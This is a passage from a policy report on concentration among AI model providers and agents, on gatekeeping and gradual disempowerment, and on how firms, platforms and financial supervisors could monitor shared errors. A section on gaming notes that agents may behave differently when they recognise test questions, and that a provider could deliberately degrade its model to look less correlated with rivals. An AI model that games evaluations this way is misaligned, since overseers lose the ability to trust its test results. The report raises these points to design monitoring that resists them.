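There seems to be no documented case of a flaw in a foundation model disabling critical services at many organisations at once. The closest evidence is Kohli's simulated market, in which a compromised provider did more damage the more agents it supplied.

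### Control over what people buy and read

*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that a gatekeeper's agent can do harm while working exactly as its owner intends. Colville (2026), who co-wrote the report, set out the argument in November in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Colville writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for ordinary users since mid-2026, and that each company wants its agent to become the one place where people shop, book holidays, read news and deal with the government.

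If one or two succeed, sellers will have to reach customers through them. The owners could then charge high commissions, favour businesses that pay for promotion, and use what they know about each person to set individual prices. Colville thinks commercial pressure would almost certainly push owners towards such practices. They could also influence politics by choosing which news people see, or by threatening to cut off access to essential services.

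The argument depends on users being unable to leave easily. Colville accepts that the risks are lower when people can switch, because a company that treats them badly will lose them. Large companies make switching harder by connecting agents to their other products. Colville counts 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft. The French competition authority is worried about this barrier, among others.

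Control over news could decide a close election even if it rarely changes anyone's mind. Suppose half of a country's voters get their news through one agent, and its choice of stories moves one in 100 of them from party B to party A. Only 0.5% of all voters change sides, but the gap between the parties changes by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-in-100 shift among the agent's users in a trial, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. It would be much cheaper to test the agent directly, for example by asking it for news about the same events with the parties' names swapped.

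Nobody needs to intend such an effect. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. One is "belief homogenization", in which people who rely on similarly trained models express a narrower range of ideas. The draft attributes this partly to the methods developers use to make models safe and pleasing to users. This harm could arise even with six competing agents if all six had similar training.

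### Would agents replace today's gatekeepers?

Agents could also weaken existing monopolies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's research initiative *Agentic Information Future* raises the possibility that they will disrupt or even replace search engines and social media as the main gatekeepers of information. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute concedes that agents may remedy weak democracy as well as cause it, but warns against relying on them as a remedy.

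*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that users would gain much from such a change. Platform companies can offer agents to people who already use their services, and they can buy or obstruct new competitors. Even a newcomer that beats them may simply take their place. The paper predicts that, by default, the first successful agents will act for platform companies, and it argues that developers should build agents that act for users instead.

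Regulators have begun trying to keep the market open. In July 2026, the European Commission required Google to give rival AI services access to Android features that Google's own services already use. The decision covers 11 features, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026). An assistant that rearranges a meeting may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply, so a rival without that access can't compete. But the same access lets another company handle private messages and act for the user. Bologa wants regulators to judge privacy and security claims on their merits, even though Google has a commercial interest in making open access look dangerous.

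The decision relies on the Digital Markets Act. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns that the law could soon be out of date because AI may change which companies stand between people and the services they use. This is a reason to base rules on what a gatekeeper can do, such as prevent switching, rather than on a list of familiar products.

Competition can also be dangerous, because a developer racing against rivals may cut back on safety tests, while one with a secure lead can take the time to run them. This is compatible with Colville's claim that competition restrains abuse, which concerns customers, who can leave an agent that overcharges them. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for tests that mainly protect strangers, so competition will do less to encourage those tests. A monopoly has the money for them, but less reason to fear losing customers if it skips them.

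### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows how a provider's influence over its model can become a security question. Anthropic's contracts barred using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the timeline. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

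On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The relevant law covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority opinion relies on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. It also cites a disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. This left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

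The judges had discussed this problem when they heard the case in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". A customer that has tested one version therefore still depends on what the provider does with the next. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach".

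The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the appeal. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected them to agree because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. They had not announced a decision when the article appeared on 20 November. Separately, on 27 August, the federal court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record the government submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

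Both sides have a point about dependence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a military can't plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives.

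Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use "normative centralization" to describe how a developer gains some of the authority that belongs to elected officials when governments buy AI with the developer's principles built in. The appeals court describes such principles in Claude, which Anthropic trains to follow a written constitution that covers values such as privacy and political freedom. But built-in limits can also protect citizens from their government, as a ban on mass surveillance is meant to do, so whether a developer's control is dangerous depends partly on what it is used to prevent.

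The majority's reasoning would apply to any provider that builds similar limits into its models, regardless of market share. But if only one company sold capable models, its principles would bind every agency, and a government that controlled that company could change the behaviour of every agent in the country. The department could remove Claude partly because other companies sold comparable models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy from a variety of providers, which would preserve that option.

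The case is limited evidence that a dominant provider could cause a catastrophe. The restrictions were known and written into contracts, and the dispute was about whether Claude would refuse to do certain things, which is very different from a provider secretly turning its agents against their users.

### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any sudden failure or abuse of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the idea that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Their argument then runs as follows:

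1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, including making decisions.
2. Organisations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones hand over control.
3. Workers lose income and bargaining power, and states come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of wages.
4. Companies and governments then have less reason to respond to what people want.
5. Losses in one area weaken people in others. For example, companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

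In a milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over the economy's direction. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems put those resources to more profitable use. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument depends on people's influence coming largely from being needed. If votes, property rights and courts kept their force after most people had stopped working, citizens could tax the profits from AI and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections also rely on human participation, and that states that no longer need their citizens' work will have little incentive to represent them. This has not been clearly tested, since no large economy has ever run mostly without human labour. The stable labour share they cite shows what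 people could lose, but is not evidence that they have begun to lose it.

Humans could lose influence even with a hundred competing providers, because the pressure to hand over control comes from competition between the organisations that use AI. Breaking up a gatekeeper could therefore reduce its power over shoppers without slowing this loss of influence, and cheaper agents might even speed it up.

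Similar systems add the risk that institutions will stop correcting one another. Suppose an agency's agent wrongly refuses 5% of benefit claims. If an appeal body's agent made independent errors, it would catch four out of five of those mistakes, leaving 1% of claims wrongly refused. If both bodies used the same model and it had the same blind spots in both roles, the appeals would catch none of the mistakes, and 5% of claims would still be wrongly refused. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment becomes more likely when several parts of society drift away from human interests together. That could happen if a few similar models worked throughout government, business and the media.

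### Four possible markets

Forecasts of any of these harms also depend on how the market develops. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that this is still unsettled. Gahntz describes four possible futures, based on whether models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to build a competitive one:

| Future | Models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Where value or advantage lies |
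|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Computing infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Companies with private data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few developers of the best models |

All four futures carry some risk of excessive concentration, and suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every one. Only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI developers. A single developer's flaw or decision would also probably reach the most people in that future.

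Cheap, interchangeable models would make it harder for a model developer to become a gatekeeper, but the companies that own the phones and apps still could. Interchangeable models also wouldn't necessarily make shared flaws less likely, since models may be easy to swap because they behave alike.

A financial shock could also change the market quickly. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash, as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most scenarios, such as requiring services to work together, making it cheaper to switch cloud providers, and using government purchasing to support alternatives.

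### Early signs

A monitor could look for the following signs, each of which may have a harmless explanation:

| Possible harm | Early sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw hits many users | Unrelated organisations report the same rare failure within days | They installed the same faulty software from another supplier |
| One flaw hits many users | AI reviewers approve planted faults that people reject | People had information that the reviewers lacked |
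| A gatekeeper abuses its position | An agent recommends its owner's products more often than blind comparisons of quality would justify | Those products work better with the agent |
| A gatekeeper abuses its position | Commissions rise but few sellers or users leave | The service has improved or costs more to run |
| People lose influence | A regulator and the firms it oversees start using the same model | People still check the important decisions independently |
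| People lose influence | Labour's share of income falls and staff overrule agents less often | Wages are growing more slowly than profits, and the agents have become more accurate |

The signs of gatekeeping and lost influence would probably develop over months or years, so a monitor could track them as trends. A dormant flaw might give no warning. To guard against one, organisations would have to rehearse working without their agents and regularly test their reviewers with planted faults. If reviewers catch all 300 faults planted in a test, a monitor can be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1% of faults of that kind, but they could still miss every flaw of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

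## Who can see a whole population of agents, and what data would they need?

Nobody can currently see a whole population of AI agents that belong to different organisations. A firm can compare its own agents, a provider can see how customers use its models, and a supervisor can question the firms it oversees, but each of them lacks data that the others hold. Each also has reasons to overlook what it could find:

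| Observer | Can see | Cannot see | Reason to hide or ignore a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm running its own agents | Its agents' models, prompts, answers and actions | Which models its rivals, suppliers and customers use | One shared model is cheaper and simpler to run |
| Platform where agents meet | Messages and deals that pass through it | Activity elsewhere, and agents' models unless its rules require disclosure | It earns more when more agents take part |
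| Model provider | Versions and usage of the models it runs | Rivals' usage, and copies of its open-weight models on other computers | News of a shared flaw could cost it customers |
| Competition authority | Sales figures and contracts that it demands in an inquiry | Whether rival models make the same mistakes | It looks for market power, which shared errors don't require |
| Financial supervisor | Suppliers and risk controls at the firms it oversees | Providers and agents outside its remit | Data collection is expensive and firms dislike it |
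| Outside researcher | Public models' answers to any question | Private prompts, real usage and real actions | Striking results are easier to publish |

The last column is inferred from each observer's position, and nobody seems to have measured how much these incentives matter in practice.

### A firm and its own agents

A firm can examine its own population of agents most easily because it can look up how it built each one and test them all together. In their 2025 report on systems with a single operator, Reid and colleagues recommend first asking whether the agents share a base model, whether they received similar additional training, and whether their prompts are so alike that they favour the same answers. All three could easily be true of five agents with different job titles.

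The firm should then give every agent the same test cases and measure how much their answers vary. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the five fraud-detection agents in their example on a mixture of legitimate payments, familiar frauds and new kinds of fraud. The entropy of the agents' verdicts on a payment is 0.97 bits if three approve it and two reject it, and 0 if all five agree. Agents that disagree about some familiar frauds but unanimously approve the new ones probably share a blind spot.

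Low entropy isn't a bad sign if all the agents are correct, so the firm needs to know which payments are fraudulent. Showing the same cases to human reviewers or a very different model would also help the firm check whether the new frauds are harder for everyone to detect. Reid and colleagues warn that measures of wording can mislead, since agents can express the same idea in different words or reach similar-looking answers by different reasoning.

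They advise firms to begin in simulation, give the agents more real work in stages, and compare several kinds of evidence. But a firm that finds a shared blind spot may have to pay for a second model and maintain both, so whoever chose the first model probably shouldn't be the only person to run the test.

### Platforms, and places without one

Gradient Institute's August 2026 report for the Australian government deals with agents that cross organisational boundaries. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to who sets the rules, and what a firm can learn about shared models shrinks with each one:

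| Tier | Who sets the rules | What a firm can learn about shared models |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Everything about its own agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under a common agreement | Only what the agreement makes others disclose |
| Open environments | No central authority | Almost nothing it can verify |

The operator of a federated setting, such as an online marketplace, sits between the participants, so it can map which agents influence which and look for groups that act alike. It can also require participants to disclose their agents' underlying models before joining, and run tests that include everyone's agents. A participant couldn't run such a test alone, because it can't accurately simulate agents whose design it can't inspect.

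Payment companies may have an even wider view. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the customer's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. Records of these purchases could show whether agents concentrate their spending among a few sellers, though not necessarily which models the agents use.

Platform monitoring doesn't work on the open internet because no operator sits between the agents. One agent might email another, read a web page that a third has edited, and use a public tool used by thousands of others. No single company would have a record of all three. Even counting the agents is difficult. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

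Reid and colleagues describe three methods that might work without a central operator, all at an early stage:

- **Monitoring by volunteers.** Organisations watch their own agents and share what they find. Those with the most to hide can simply stay out.
- **Statistical detection from a partial view.** A monitor estimates what the whole population is doing from the part it can see. If it sees a random 20% of agents, it sees both members of only 4% of pairs (0.2 × 0.2). That could still be enough in a large population, but volunteers are unlikely to be a random sample.
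- **Federated aggregation.** Organisations combine summaries instead of raw records, much as trading platforms could pool private totals.

Reid and colleagues propose these methods for noticing when a few agents gain disproportionate capability or influence. Detecting shared error would be harder, because the monitor would also need to know which answers were wrong.

All three methods would work better if agents had reliable identities. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues say the closest parallel is Let's Encrypt, which became nearly universal by automatically issuing free certificates for secure web connections. Withdrawing an agent's credential is also a problem, because current decentralised systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.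 Reid and colleagues argue that monitoring will be much cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents are operating.

### Providers, competition authorities and researchers

A provider is best placed to notice a flaw in its own model. If agents at hundreds of companies start making the same odd mistake after an update, the provider can connect cases that each company sees in isolation. But the provider may not see what an agent eventually does with an answer, and it can't tell from its own records whether rival models have the same flaw. Reid and colleagues note that organisations tend to discover incidents internally and not share what they learn.

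The French competition authority's published estimate of market share came from a commercial data company. A competition authority could settle many disagreements about market share by demanding sales figures, but those figures contain no information about errors.

Researchers can put the same questions to many companies' models, and much of the evidence on error correlation comes from such tests. But they usually have to write their own prompts, so they test the models rather than the agents firms use. They also depend on providers for access to closed models.

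### What financial supervisors have begun to track

The most developed official proposals come from finance. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 survey responses, nearly all from national authorities in 19 jurisdictions. The board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis, coordinates the work of financial authorities, but its decisions aren't legally binding on them.

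To track dependence on providers, it suggests counting:

- the share of firms' AI applications that come from outside suppliers
- the critical AI services that rely on one provider or a closely connected group
- the systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI services.

It also suggests comparing the price and performance of alternative services, to judge how easily a firm could replace one.

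To monitor correlated behaviour, the board suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model or set of training data, testing whether the use of AI is associated with price movements, and finding out how much trading and lending AI does without human approval. These are all proxies. The board says direct indicators, such as measures of how AI models interact or stress test results, don't yet exist.

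Outages are one way to measure dependence more directly. The board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT, but not that it leads them to make the same trades. A supervisor could look for this effect by checking whether investors' trades become less alike during an outage.

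The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority publish some of the best figures on concentration. In their 2024 survey, outside suppliers implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main model providers, the top three received 44% of mentions, up from 18%. A mention counts the same whether the firm is running a small trial or depends on the provider for a critical service. Firms rated about 16% of the uses implemented by suppliers as highly material. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that monitoring of AI would have to be flexible and forward-looking.

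IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, surveyed AI in capital markets and reported in March 2025 that data were too scarce to monitor correlations properly. Researchers at ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, counted AI-related terms in investment funds' documents, but these counts may reveal more about marketing than about use. In the first half of 2025, Italian authorities commissioned a survey of all the financial firms they supervise. EU law requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, but a contract with a cloud company doesn't necessarily identify the model behind a service.

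The Financial Stability Board's survey found these gaps:

| What supervisors lack | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An agreed definition of AI | Countries' figures aren't comparable |
| A consistent way to classify modified models | Some firms call an adapted outside model "third-party" and others call it "internally developed" |
| Data on correlated decisions | Only a few authorities collect any |
| Good evidence on which services are critical | Authorities mostly rely on firms' own judgement |
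| Direct data from AI providers | Surveys generally go to financial firms, and many providers are outside supervisors' remit |
| Frequent updates | Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often |

Infrequent data updates may be the easiest gap to underestimate. A model can go through several versions between two annual surveys, so a supervisor could miss a shared flaw that appeared in March and disappeared in June.

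In 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) turned its attention partly to cyber attacks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned about the risks of the most advanced AI and the possibility of a disorderly fall in markets. Bailey also asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*). In October, the board published 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). These practices are useful within each firm, but they can't show whether the firms that follow them have all bought the same model.

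### Does the EU AI Act cover correlation between models?

The EU AI Act covers a serious flaw in one widely used model much better than the same flaw shared by several models. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market because of their reach or foreseeable harm that can spread at scale. A provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyber attacks.

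The EU AI Act takes some account of concentration, because a model's reach is one of the criteria for deciding whether it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

But the duties apply to each provider's own model, and nothing in the Act explicitly requires a provider to check whether its model makes the same mistakes as a rival's. Suppose three models each handle a third of companies' invoices and all miss the same type of fraud. Each provider could assess its own model carefully and still not discover that switching to either of the others wouldn't protect a company from that fraud.

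The European Commission's AI Office is better placed to find this out, because it can request access to models to investigate systemic risks. It could plausibly use that power to ask several models the same questions, although the AI Act doesn't require it to.

### A minimum data set

A monitor could learn a great deal from four kinds of data:

| Data | What it is for | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
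| The model and version behind each agent, and any later modifications | Finding agents with a common origin | Firms that run agents, and their suppliers |
| Each model's share of decisions and of the money at stake | Finding out how far one flaw could reach | Providers, platforms and firms |
| Answers to a common set of test questions | Measuring shared error | Whoever runs the tests |
| Timed records of actions | Separating a common trigger from copying, and measuring real effects | Firms and platforms |

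The original model and any modifications to it need separate entries, so that a firm can't hide a common origin by calling an adapted model its own. Firms should update these entries whenever they change a model. Usage shares could be reported monthly, with a new round of test questions after each major release.

Combining the data reveals more than any one part. Suppose three models handle 50%, 30% and 20% of decisions. Tests show an error correlation of 0.7 between agents that use the same model and 0.4 between agents that use different ones. The chance that two random decisions came from the same model is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38. The average error correlation across the market is therefore:

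0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.51

At that correlation, any number of agents would be equivalent to about two independent ones. Neither market shares alone nor a leaderboard can provide this figure.

A monitor needs accurate trade times because two agents that sell the same shares within a few seconds could be copying each other or reacting to the same news. If the second agent sold before it could have seen the first sale, a common trigger is more likely. But if the firms' clocks differ by ten seconds, the monitor can't tell which sale came first.

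The test also needs enough questions to estimate error correlation precisely. Suppose two agents each get a fifth of questions wrong and have a true error correlation of 0.4. A test of 200 questions would usually give an estimate between about 0.24 and 0.56, a range too wide for most decisions. With 2,000 questions, the range narrows to about 0.35 to 0.45.

A short list of requirements may also be easier to enforce. Respondents to the Financial Stability Board's survey recommended asking firms only a few valuable questions, and one authority said its voluntary survey got a very high response because it was simple.

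### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

Timed records are the most sensitive part of the data set because they can reveal a person's purchases or a fund's trading strategy. A monitor rarely needs them for everyone all the time. Firms could keep detailed records for a fixed period, send the monitor only totals, and release the details for a particular hour if the totals triggered an alarm.

Firms may also regard their choice of model as a trade secret. A supervisor could collect the names in confidence and publish only how many firms use each model. Replacing the names with codes would work only if every firm used the same code for the same model; otherwise nobody could find the overlaps. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes digital credentials that let an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough money without disclosing its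 bank balance. A similar credential could reveal an agent's model only to the monitor.

An agent that recognises a test question may behave differently from usual. A monitor can make recognition less likely by sending some questions through the same channels as ordinary work, with the firm's permission. It should also test the finished agent, including its prompt and tools, since a provider could prepare its underlying model for the test without changing how customers' agents behave. These precautions can't rule out deception because, as Reid and colleagues point out, no finite set of tests can prove that a determined agent can't do something, even though one example is enough to show that it can.

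A provider could even lower its error correlation by making its model worse. If the model gave random wrong answers to some questions it could get right, its errors would look less like its rivals', but all the original shared mistakes would remain. To catch this, a monitor should also track accuracy and count the questions that several agents get wrong together, since adding new mistakes can't reduce that count.

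### What could a monitor do after an alarm?

The monitor should first repeat the test with new questions and look for a cause, unless serious harm is already under way. If the problem is real, it can privately warn the affected firms and ask them to have people, or a model shown to be different, check the decisions most likely to be wrong. A public warning might reach more users, but attackers could also learn from it which flaw to exploit.

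If that isn't enough, firms can set hard limits on how fast their agents act, how much they spend and how often they use particular tools. A platform can slow agents down, restrict them further, or pause the whole system. Reversing the damage is harder, because a firm alone can't undo a purchase or recover data that its agent has sent to another organisation. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms agree in advance on cancellation periods for high-value deals.

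Nobody can currently halt everyone's agents across the open internet. A halt would have to cover platforms, tool directories and identity services with different owners, and no standards body has brought those owners together to plan one. It's unclear whether an operator that stopped everyone's agents would be legally protected if the alarm was false. A financial supervisor has more power over the firms it regulates, but it may have none over the company that supplies their model.

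Even a correct alarm could make the market more fragile. Suppose three models have market shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a monitor tells everyone to stop using the largest. If all those users move to the second model, its share will rise to 90% and the HHI will rise from 4,600 to 8,200. A monitor that recommends switching should therefore test the alternatives for the same flaw first, then spread users across several of them and stagger the moves.
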